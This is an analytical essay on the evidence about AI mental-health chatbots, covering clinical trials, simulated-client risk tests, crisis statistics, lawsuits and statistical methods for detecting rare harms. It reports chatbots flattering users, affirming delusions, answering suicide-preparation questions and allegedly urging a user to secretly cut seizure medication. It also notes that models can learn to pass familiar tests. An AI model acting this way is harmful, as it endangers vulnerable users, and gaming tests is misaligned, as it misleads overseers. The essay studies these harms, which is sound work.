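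An AI helper could be clearly worse than a therapist and still do good overall, depending on what care its users would otherwise have had. In depression trials, about 5% of adults in therapy deteriorated, compared with 13% in control groups. As a rough illustration, if half of a helper's users would otherwise have had therapy and half would have had nothing, the helper would reduce the total number of deteriorations as long as its own rate stayed below 9%. If nine in ten would have had nothing, that limit would rise to about 12%.

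The calculation depends on who the users are, which developers seldom know. It is different for a chatbot that mainly reaches people on long waiting lists than for one that persuades people to put off seeing a doctor. People without treatment may also get help from friends or family, and a companion app could take up time they would have spent with them. The trials' control groups don't exactly represent people with no help either, because some participants in them received ordinary care.

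The lack of alternatives is a good reason to offer imperfect help, but it also makes rare failures more dangerous. If a chatbot gives terrible advice to someone who also sees a therapist, the therapist may notice. Someone with no other help has to notice it alone, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

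## What trials, tests and incidents show about AI helpers

Researchers running clinical trials of AI helpers screen participants beforehand and often read their conversations, so the trials measure how well the helpers work under supervision. People who turn to an AI helper in a crisis usually do so without supervision. Evidence about how AI helpers behave unsupervised has to come from tests, company figures and individual cases.

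### Therabot and its supervisors

The best-known trial tested Therabot, Dartmouth's therapy chatbot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

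After four weeks, the PHQ-9 scores of depressed Therabot users had fallen by 6.1 points on average, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Heinz and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder concerns, depending on when they measured it.

These are large effects for about six hours of typing, but the headline figure makes them look larger. Dartmouth announced that Therabot's users had an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms after eight weeks, which was a fall of 7.9 points. People on the waiting list, who had no access to Therabot, improved by 4.2 points, more than half as much.

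The senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The effects resemble those that trials of human therapy report before correction for bias. But nobody in the trial saw a therapist, and Heinz and colleagues say future research should include an active control condition and a comparison with in-person therapy.

Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. About 100 users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. The 15 interventions could have involved as many as one user in seven.

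These numbers are modest, and Therabot may have done little or no lasting harm. But a clinical team was reading the conversations, and the trial can't show what would have happened to those users without it. The first author, Michael Heinz, told Dartmouth that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

### Average benefit across other trials

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, gives a smaller estimate. In ten trials with 1,301 participants, CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). That is about 2 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. In eight trials, the effect on anxiety was 0.03, which is practically zero.

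*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, published in June 2026, pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found a similar average effect on depression, 0.46. The confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 1.02, which includes zero. The paper also gives a p-value of .01, which does not fit that interval. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, is even wider, from a benefit of 1.50 to a harm of 0.58. A developer therefore can't infer from the average that its own chatbot works.

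The benefit may also fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot needs to be designed for therapy to help, which comparisons with a waiting list can't show. Of 147 adults, one group used ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for small practical steps forward. Another group talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) about whatever was bothering them, and the rest got no treatment. After three weeks, ChatMind had reduced depression scores on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 standard deviations relative to no treatment, and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale.

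The near tie resembles the dodo bird verdict, but with groups of 44 and 60, the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions the researchers asked for, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

A smaller pilot shows that a chatbot's apparent benefit can depend on the measure used. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) assigned 45 university students to a chatbot for mindfulness skills, a general chatbot or a static web page. The mood of the students' messages improved more with the specialised chatbot than with the general one, by about one standard deviation. Differences were less apparent in the students' questionnaire answers, so a company that analysed only its chat logs would have seen a clearer benefit than the students reported.

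Averages can also hide how many people get nothing from a helper. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults who used an AI model trained for mental health. Hull works for Slingshot AI, a company that builds such a model. Over ten weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations on average and anxiety by 0.79. But the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responding, 37.1% as improving and 5.7% as improving rapidly.

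The pilot had no control group, so some of the 0.93 improvement would have happened anyway. For example, Hlynsson and colleagues report that in the trial of the AI assistants Anna and Judith, social anxiety among people on the waiting list fell by 0.54 standard deviations in four weeks. About the same share of therapy clients with depression don't respond, so the 57.2% is not a sign of harm. But it does mean that the typical user did not experience the average improvement.

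### AI against human therapists

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), a Swedish trial, offers the most direct comparison with people. It randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Five groups worked through the same nine online lessons over nine weeks, and the sixth was a waiting list. Four of the five also got written feedback on their homework about once a week, two from therapists and two from OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.1. The researchers told half of the participants who got feedback the truth about who wrote it and misled the other half.

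The trial used a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether AI feedback was worse than human feedback by more than a set margin. The margin was 3.3 points on a social anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 68. At the end, people with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback. The confidence interval ran from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse, so the trial did not establish that AI feedback was within the 3.3-point margin. A Bayesian analysis gave a 79% probability that the difference was too small to matter and a 17% probability that AI feedback was meaningfully worse.

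Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reported that social anxiety had improved "almost equally". That is a fair description of the best estimate, but it leaves out how uncertain the estimate is. The trial stopped at 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and only 96 of the 176 people due to get feedback completed the final questionnaire.

A more basic problem is that the feedback may have had no effect. People who got the lessons without feedback improved about as much as those who got both, although this comparison is also imprecise. If a therapist's weekly message adds nothing to the lessons, a machine can match it without being good at therapy, and generic automated praise might have done as well.

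The trial is more informative about belief. Herbener and Damholdt's theory predicts that the same kind words help less when people think a machine wrote them. Before treatment, 74% of applicants rated human feedback as more credible. But telling participants that the feedback came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to the alliance. The deception only partly worked. On a scale from 0 (certain it was AI) to 100 (certain it was human), people told "human" averaged 46.5 and people told "AI" averaged 26.5. Few were convinced that a person was writing, so the trial was a weak test of the theory.

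Other comparisons rate what AI helpers write. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts who did not know the source of each reply rated GPT-5.2's replies 5.30 on average for therapeutic quality and a human therapist's 3.52. They judged the replies partly by the principles of acceptance and commitment therapy. GPT-5.2 followed these principles 90% of the time and the therapist 38%, so the therapist may have been using a different approach. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models match trained therapists in motivational interviewing, a way of drawing out a client's own reasons to change.

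Whole sessions seem harder for chatbots than single replies. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's live sessions on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot was remarkably empathic but could not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

High ratings may not predict recovery. Among trainee therapists in Reading, skill ratings did not significantly correlate with clients' average outcomes.

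The claim that a machine does about as well as a human on average is therefore plausible in a limited form. For adults with mild or moderate depression, chatbots seem to produce an effect over a few weeks that is not far below that of therapy, for which half a standard deviation is a reasonable estimate. The evidence for anxiety is worse. None of these trials compared an AI with a therapist who treated a client from start to finish, so the claim rests on comparing separate trials with different people and control groups.

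### What the trials report about harm

Researchers describe harm in chatbot trials so differently that the same trial can look safe or worrying. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a CBT chatbot, reports that the Therabot researchers noted no adverse events, but it doesn't mention the 15 staff interventions. "No adverse events" and the count of interventions can both be accurate, because a suicidal message that staff deal with in time need not count as an adverse event. But a reader who saw only "no adverse events" would not guess that anyone had needed help.

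The Swedish trial checked for harm more thoroughly, using a list of 20 possible negative effects. People with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 of these effects and people with human feedback 3.7, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most common complaint was more anxiety, a usual side effect of exposure. Eleven people (9.8%) reported suicidal thoughts, but Hlynsson and colleagues attributed no serious adverse events to the treatment.

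A comparison with human therapists would require rates of reliable deterioration, which none of these figures provide. The Swedish results allow a rough estimate. If changes in score followed a bell curve, about 3% of the people with AI feedback and 1% of those with human feedback would have reliably deteriorated. With 48 people in each group, that is one or two people against one or none, which is too few to distinguish a threefold difference in harm from no difference.

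Kuta and colleagues report no adverse events among 104 people who used ChatMind or ChatGPT. A trial of that size would usually miss a harm that affected one user in 1,000.

The larger gap is that the trials include few of the people whom an AI helper is most likely to harm, while a public app accepts everyone. Kuta's team excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and the Swedish team excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide. Such exclusions are ethically sensible. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one automatic safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found none serious enough for a phone call, but this study also left out people at higher risk.

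*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that most studies mention safety, some in much more depth than others. It describes precautions such as training on selected data or filtering risky content. A study can list many of these precautions without reporting how often something still went wrong.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Symptom scales may also miss gradual harm, as when a user feels better after each conversation but sees less and less of other people. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied this in 2025 in a four-week randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 people. According to eWeek's summary, chatbots, especially those with a voice, eased loneliness at first, but heavy use led to greater isolation and emotional dependence.

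The experiment's design doesn't justify the words "led to." The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk each day. Heavy users were lonelier at the end, which could mean that heavy use made them lonely or that lonely people had more reason to talk to a chatbot. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ordinary use made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

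In Hull and colleagues' pilot, by contrast, people who used the AI more had better outcomes, and loneliness fell on average. This is equally weak evidence of benefit, since people tend to keep using something they feel is helping. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly assign how much participants use the AI, for example by limiting some to 15 minutes a day.

### Differences between systems

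In 2025 a team at Stanford tested whether language models meet the standards that guidelines set for human therapists. They gave the models short descriptions of people with various conditions and asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Larger and newer models, including GPT-4o, were no better than older ones.

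The team also wrote messages with signs of delusions, mania or suicidal thoughts. In one, a user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question that makes sense mainly as preparation for suicide. Some chatbots expressed sympathy about the job and then answered the question. The models replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time, and human therapists did so much less often. Because these tests used single messages or short exchanges, they show that such failures can happen but don't measure how often users encounter them or how they affect users.

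*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* tries to go further by simulating the client's reaction. Its 15 simulated clients have alcohol use disorder and run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each message from the AI therapist, the client model updates ten scores from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness and craving, explains the changes, then replies. Between weekly sessions, a language model writes a diary of the client's week and decides whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse, dropout or suicide.

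The researchers tested GPT-5 twice, once with almost no instructions and once with detailed instructions to use motivational interviewing and follow a crisis protocol. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same detailed instructions. The fourth system was Character.AI's "Psychologist", a character with over 91 million conversations. For comparison, some simulated clients read an official booklet about drinking instead. Each helper had 30 clients for up to four sessions:

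| Helper | Adverse outcomes of all kinds | Episodes of severe psychological breakdown | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, therapy instructions | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5, therapy instructions | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The absolute numbers are not credible as forecasts, because real people with alcohol problems don't fare nearly as badly as the simulated clients. Thirteen of the 150 simulated clients in the table died by suicide within a month, and those who read a harmless booklet averaged 16 adverse outcomes each. The simulation seems to produce disasters readily, perhaps because a language model writing a dramatic character's diary tends to add events to the story.

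The comparisons between helpers are more useful because all the helpers had the same clients. GPT-5 had two thirds more adverse outcomes with the therapy instructions than without them, although it checked for suicide risk more often. Changing GPT-5's instructions made a larger difference than switching to Gemini with the same instructions. A developer that tests a model before adding its own therapy prompt has therefore not tested the final product.

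The ranking also depends on which outcome is counted, which a single safety score would have hidden. GPT-5 with minimal instructions had the fewest adverse outcomes overall but three suicides, while the AI version that did worst overall had one. The differences in suicides are far too small to be statistically significant, so they are not a reason to choose one system over another.

The researchers also built a deliberately cruel therapist to check that their method could recognise malpractice. All of its clients dropped out after one session. They expressed fewer self-harm crises than clients of the ordinary systems, probably because they left before they could. Real users can also leave early, so a low crisis count in a company's logs may partly reflect people who gave up on the product.

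The transcripts suggest how a friendly reply can do damage. One simulated client compared his depression to a flooded mine, and Character.AI's "Psychologist" discussed how he might feel his way along the walls. He answered each suggestion by describing the mine as worse, until he said there was no "me" left. In another conversation, the chatbot agreed that his father had seen him as a broken tool and predicted that he would break again. Therapists call this co-rumination, in which two people go over a problem again and again without looking for a way out. Character.AI formed a much better alliance with clients than the cruel therapist did, so an alliance score would not have revealed the danger.

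Nine people with knowledge of addiction treatment rated the simulated clients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. Some thought the dialogue sounded like two AIs stuck in a loop. This is a serious objection because a human client might have changed the subject or ended the conversation.

Tests of general medical advice also find clear differences between models. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians rated 888 answers. They judged 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 5% of Claude's. The questions were not about mental health, but if a similar gap exists there, it matters which system people use.

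All the models in these comparisons are from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. Most of the evidence that newer versions are safer comes from the developers. Besides the improvement in difficult mental health conversations described earlier, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91%. The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI defined an acceptable reply and wrote the test, and nobody followed the users to see whether they were better off.

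An update can also make a model worse for every user at once, as happened in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days but kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *ChatGPT Coached Her Off the Pills, Suit Says* (2026). Lawsuits allege that the model continued to encourage dangerous decisions during that time. If the lawsuits are right, OpenAI fixed the obvious fault but left a rarer one in place for more than nine months.

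### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 indicate that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

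Such figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. A crisis line would have a far higher share of suicidal callers, but that wouldn't mean it makes people suicidal. The figure for attachment comes closer to measuring a possible effect of the product, though some of these users may have been isolated before they started using it.

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* correctly argues that, with so many users, nobody should be surprised that some die by suicide. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week. This would happen even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of those people would have talked to it on their last day.

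The companies can't claim innocence either, because of the same arithmetic. If ChatGPT raised that rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, which no one could distinguish from the other 72,000 by counting. A 1% decrease would save as many people, but they would never appear in a news story. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the rate, researchers would need to know what happened to users after their conversations and compare them with similar people who talked to a different system or to none.

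*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others, found surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had turned to language models for mental health. The team also searched for evidence of harm and, as SmarterArticles reports, narrowed 3,137 papers to 119. These describe 22 types of harm. But the review concludes that it is still unclear how often made-up information, bias and excessive agreement occur and how they affect users.

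### Delusions, deaths and lawsuits

Case reports can show that a kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* collected cases from the press, including at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. In other cases, people became delusional or paranoid after long use, and some went to hospital. Many had come to see the chatbot as a trusted friend or a superior intelligence.

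Press reports are a poor sample, because journalists choose striking cases and rarely have medical records. Clinicians' reports are more reliable on diagnosis. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* draws on 35 sources, including case reports, and proposes a "delusional feedback loop", in which a user mentions a false belief and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. The user takes this as confirmation and returns with a stronger version of the belief.

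The loop is plausible because some models readily agree with people. But the clinical reports it builds on describe symptoms that coincided with chatbot use, and psychosis often begins with sleeplessness and a new obsession, so someone may talk to a chatbot all night because they are becoming ill. The chatbot could still make the illness worse, for instance by telling them that their family is wrong to worry.

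In lawsuits, plaintiffs can produce complete chat logs, which the other sources of evidence lack. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 at the age of 31, sued OpenAI that October. They say ChatGPT persuaded their daughter to reduce her seizure medication and hide this from her neurologist. The New York Times reviewed 270,000 messages from her chats, according to Ghosts in the Machine. That is hundreds of times as many as the average Therabot user sent, and no trial comes near that amount of use. A depression questionnaire would not have detected the danger, since someone can be in good spirits while they stop taking a drug they need.

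Other complaints allege that chatbots contributed to harm in different ways. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. An earlier suit accuses Character.AI of contributing to the suicide of a 14-year-old. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

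An AI helper may harm someone other than its user, and measures of client outcomes would not record that harm. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026).

These are allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. The number of suits also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Eight US states sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and repeated long passages across their suits. Most people who are harmed, from whatever cause, never sue.

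A court can establish from the logs what a chatbot wrote, and that matters even if nobody can prove what the user would otherwise have done. If a therapist advised a client with epilepsy to secretly cut her medication, a professional board would act without waiting for a randomized trial. The same advice from a chatbot would be unacceptable whether or not it caused the user's death, and a developer that finds it in its logs has enough reason to look for similar replies.

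## How to test for harm that an average would miss

Chat logs and lawsuits reveal harm after it has happened. To find it sooner, researchers have to follow far more people than a normal therapy trial includes and look at individuals as well as averages.

### How many users a safety claim needs

Suppose 200 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them comes to serious harm. If the true risk were 1.5%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm (0.985²⁰⁰), so the trial can't rule out a risk that high. At that rate, 15,000 of a million users would come to serious harm.

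For *n* users, the highest risk that a clean result leaves open is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this is close to:

$$p_{\text{max}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. By the same rule, a trial has to follow 3,000 users without one case to rule out harm to 1 in 1,000. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, similarly find that it takes about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 1,000. A fairly safe system could easily fail this test, since one that harmed 1 user in 2,000 would have a 78% chance of causing at least one case in a trial of 3,000.

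The rule is less useful for harms that also happen without the chatbot, such as reliable deterioration, because some users will get worse in any case. Researchers then have to compare two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

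To detect a doubling in the rate of a harm from 1% to 2%, a trial needs 2,300 people in each group, or 4,600 in total. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes 47,000 people in total, while the typical depression trial has 67.

A trial of automated feedback on an online depression test was too small to show whether the feedback made people worse. According to *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, 5.7% of people who got standard feedback had deteriorated after a month, compared with 2.9% of those who got none. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.89 to 4.34, so the feedback may have slightly reduced deterioration or more than quadrupled it. After six months the difference had reversed, with 4.1% deteriorating in the feedback group and 6.8% in the group without it. The paper describes the rates as "not higher" with feedback, but this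 is true only in the sense that the differences weren't statistically significant.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 60 of 3,000 users have a history of psychosis and none of them comes to harm, the risk for people like them could still be 5%. A count of zero may also mean that researchers didn't look hard enough, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they searched for harm, how many people they followed, and for how long. A four-week trial can't rule out dependence that takes a year to develop.

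### What therapists miss and questionnaires catch

No therapist sees thousands of clients a year, so psychotherapy services can't wait for statistics of this kind. Some of them try to catch failing treatments one client at a time, through routine outcome monitoring. Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, describes the version he developed:

1. Before each session, the client spends about five minutes on the OQ-45, a questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily roles. Scores run from 0 to 180, and a change of 14 points counts as reliable.
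2. Software compares the score with an expected recovery curve, which it calculates from the progress of earlier clients.
3. If the client is doing much worse than expected, the software alerts the therapist that the client is "not on track".
4. The client answers 40 more questions about the alliance, motivation, social support and recent events. The therapist gets the results with a list of possible responses.

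In one of Lambert's examples, a student kept asking her therapist what he thought of various wedding gowns. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alert, he saw that she had reported problems with social support, and realised that her parents disapproved of the man she was marrying. He suggested a session with them.

The case for using software rests largely on a study by Hannan and colleagues, *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005). For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, said after every session whether they expected the client to leave therapy worse off. Although they knew that about 8% of clients would, they predicted it for only 3 of 550 (0.5%, not the 0.01% Lambert gives). Forty clients did get worse. The therapists had identified just one of them, and the experienced therapists had identified none.

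According to Lambert, the statistical method identified 36 of the 40. The study's abstract says it identified all of them by the end of therapy and 85% by the third session. But the comparison with therapists was uneven, because "worse off" meant a higher OQ-45 score, and the method had access to those scores while the therapists did not. The method also raises many false alarms. Lambert estimates that 20% to 40% of clients go off track at some point. At that rate, 110 to 220 of the 550 clients would have set off an alert, and only one alert in three to six would have been correct.

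In six early studies of feedback that Lambert's group pooled, 20.1% of off-track clients deteriorated in usual care, compared with 5.5% when therapists got both the alert and the list of responses. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system. Later research has been less favourable. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews 11 meta-analyses. In the largest, which covers 58 studies and 21,699 clients, feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.17 for off-track clients, which is less than one point on the PHQ-9. Other estimates for off-track clients range from 0.21 to 0.53, and the highest comes from the six studies Lambert's group pooled.

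One reason for the small effect is that therapists often ignore the feedback. In some trials up to half of them didn't use it, and in one a third never opened a report. Alerts also seem to need advice attached, since de Jong and colleagues cite evidence that an alert alone can demoralise therapists. A few studies of people with severe mood or personality disorders, who are among those a safety system most needs to protect, found no benefit and possibly some harm.

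### Monitoring people who use AI helpers

An AI helper could carry out the first three steps more easily than a clinic. It could ask the questions in conversation, score the answers at once and compare them with those of thousands of earlier users. Responding to an alert is harder. In a clinic, the alert goes to a therapist who can change the treatment. If a chatbot gets the alert and continues the conversation, the problem is left to the same system that may be causing it.

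The alternative is to have clinicians read the flagged conversations. If a million users were monitored and 20% of them each triggered one alert, spending 15 minutes on each alert would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 clinicians working full time for a year. A large company could afford that, but it would also need somewhere to refer people who need treatment.

A human reviewer is also useful because a worse score doesn't always mean the client is doing worse. Savela (2015), in *5 Lessons Learned Monitoring Psychotherapy Process and Outcomes*, describes a client whose well-being score had dropped considerably by his fourth session. Savela, who was then in training, suggested an assessment by a psychiatrist. A week later the client explained that he had started to answer more honestly because therapy felt safer, and that her reaction had disappointed and angered him. A chatbot with a fixed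 rule for falling scores could make this mistake with thousands of users.

Many users will leave without giving a final score, as therapy clients do when they drop out. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot, 600 answer the last questionnaire, and 12 of those got worse. The developer could report a rate of 2%. If none of the missing 400 got worse, the true rate is 1.2%, but if 10% of them did, it is 5.2%. An honest report would give that range. The developer could narrow it by contacting a random sample of the people who left.

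Therapy also has a last session, when a service can take the final score, but use of a companion app may have no clear end. A developer that chooses the end date afterwards can choose one that makes the results look good. It would be better to set the dates in advance, for example three, six and twelve months after first use, and to survey everyone then, including people who have stopped using the app.

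These tests require a company to keep records of its users' mental health. Some users would reasonably object, and those with the most to hide might answer less honestly or go elsewhere. A developer could instead recruit volunteers who agree to answer regular questionnaires and to be contacted if they leave. Volunteers are probably more stable than other users, so the panel would need to include enough people at high risk.

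If the developer updates the model in week four, a user's score in week eight reflects two different versions, so the records have to show which version was used in each conversation. The developer could also use the update as an experiment by giving the new version to a random half of the panel first and comparing the two halves. With 23,500 people in each half, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting that the update had doubled a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. A general assistant has many times that number of users, but it is difficult to get them to report how they are.

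### Ranking helpers and raising an early alarm

Services can use the same scores to compare therapists. In *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service*, James, Saxon and Barkham (2024) adjusted each therapist's results for case mix, then ranked the therapists in a caterpillar plot, each with a 95% confidence interval. A therapist stands out only if the whole interval lies above or below the average.

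In one study, a therapy service had poor results. Managers first introduced weekly individual supervision and closer checks on treatment decisions. Later, therapists met in small groups to practise particular skills. Among the 35 therapists who stayed throughout, the therapist effect fell from 4.9% to 4.7% after the first change and to 1.8% after the second. The share of clients who improved reliably rose from just under 50% to 56%. There was no comparison service, and estimates from 35 therapists are imprecise, so the practice groups may not have caused these changes. But the average alone would not have shown that the therapists' results were becoming more alike.

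Waiting until the whole interval is below average protects therapists from false accusations at the expense of clients. Suppose that 1% of an average therapist's clients deteriorate, and that each therapist sees 60 clients. This is how two possible rules would work:

| The service flags a therapist after | Average therapists flagged by bad luck | Therapists with triple the normal rate who are flagged |
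|---|---|---|
| 3 deteriorated clients | 2% | 27% |
| 2 deteriorated clients | 12% | 54% |

The stricter rule misses almost three quarters of the therapists it is meant to find. The looser rule is better if being flagged only leads to a talk with a supervisor, but worse if being flagged can end a career.

In *The Implications of Therapist Effects for Routine Practice, Policy, and Training*, Boswell, Kraus and colleagues (2017) cite a simulation in which replacing the worst 5% of therapists produced thousands more successful treatments over ten years. They nevertheless recommend extra training for therapists who struggle. They also oppose publishing individual results, because therapists who fear for their livelihoods would stop cooperating.

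A false alarm about software does less damage, since a developer can delay an update for a week without seriously harming anyone, and this justifies a low threshold for raising one. The argument about cooperation still applies, because a company that expects bad publicity from its data may prefer not to collect any. Comparisons between AI products also need to adjust for case mix, meaning differences in who uses each product. Otherwise, a companion app that attracts very lonely people will look worse than a general assistant, even if the app helps such people at least as much.

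### Tests that look for the worst reply

Before release, developers can test a system with scripted messages or simulated clients. An average score on such a test can hide harm, just as an average in a trial can. Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, testers also have to repeat each message many times, and the 3/*n* rule applies to the repeats. If all of 100 replies are acceptable, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 acceptable replies, and the result applies only to that exact message.

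The worst reply from a series of runs is worth reporting, but it means little without the number of runs, because a developer could make its system look safer by testing it less. If a system fails on average once in 100 attempts, a tester who runs it three times has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure, while one who runs it 100 times has about a 63% chance.

Length of use matters for a similar reason. The average Therabot user sent 260 messages. If each reply had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, about 23% of users who sent that many messages would get at least one bad reply. The risks probably aren't independent, because a mistake stays in the text the model uses to produce its next reply. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* argues that harm in therapy mostly builds up over many exchanges, for example when the therapist keeps dismissing what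 the client feels. Each reply may look safe on its own, so a test of single messages would miss the harm.

When developers have data on real users, they can report the full distribution of outcomes, including how many people got worse by any amount, by 6 points and by 10, and how many never answered. They should give these figures separately for people with severe depression, signs of psychosis or mania, or recent self-harm, and for minors and heavy users. After each update they need to repeat all the tests, even those the previous version passed, because a change that fixes one fault can cause another. They should also keep some test messages out of the training data, since a model can learn to pass a familiar test without becoming safer.

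### Whether simulated clients predict real harm

Simulated clients let testers run long conversations without endangering anyone, but they are useful for measuring harm only if they react to a bad helper as people would. *Assessing Risks* describes two attempts to check this for its 15 simulated clients with alcohol problems.

In the first, each simulated client filled in standard questionnaires. The answers closely matched the traits the researchers had assigned, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the prompt stated how hopeless the client was, so the result mainly shows that the model can follow a description.

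In the second, six psychology professionals and three graduate students rated the clients' realism. The lowest rating, 3.47 out of 5, was for whether a client could pass for a real patient. The highest, 4.27, was for whether the diary and the bad events between sessions made clinical sense. The high rating isn't evidence of accuracy, because a relapse after a bad session makes clinical sense however often it happens in real life.

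The paper also notes that no study has shown that human actors who play patients can detect or predict deterioration or other harm from treatment. It attributes this to actors only pretending, so the therapist's words don't really affect them. But a language model playing the client isn't depressed either, and its hopelessness score rises because it was instructed to update the number. Language models also judge the conversations, and if client, helper and judge were trained on similar text, all three may fail to react to a reply that would hurt a person.

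A better check would be to run the simulation on several AI systems whose effects on real users researchers have already measured, and see whether it ranks them correctly. The check needs more than four systems, because a random ranking of four would be perfect one time in 24. Without such evidence, simulations are useful for finding failures to fix but unreliable for estimating how many people a system will harm.

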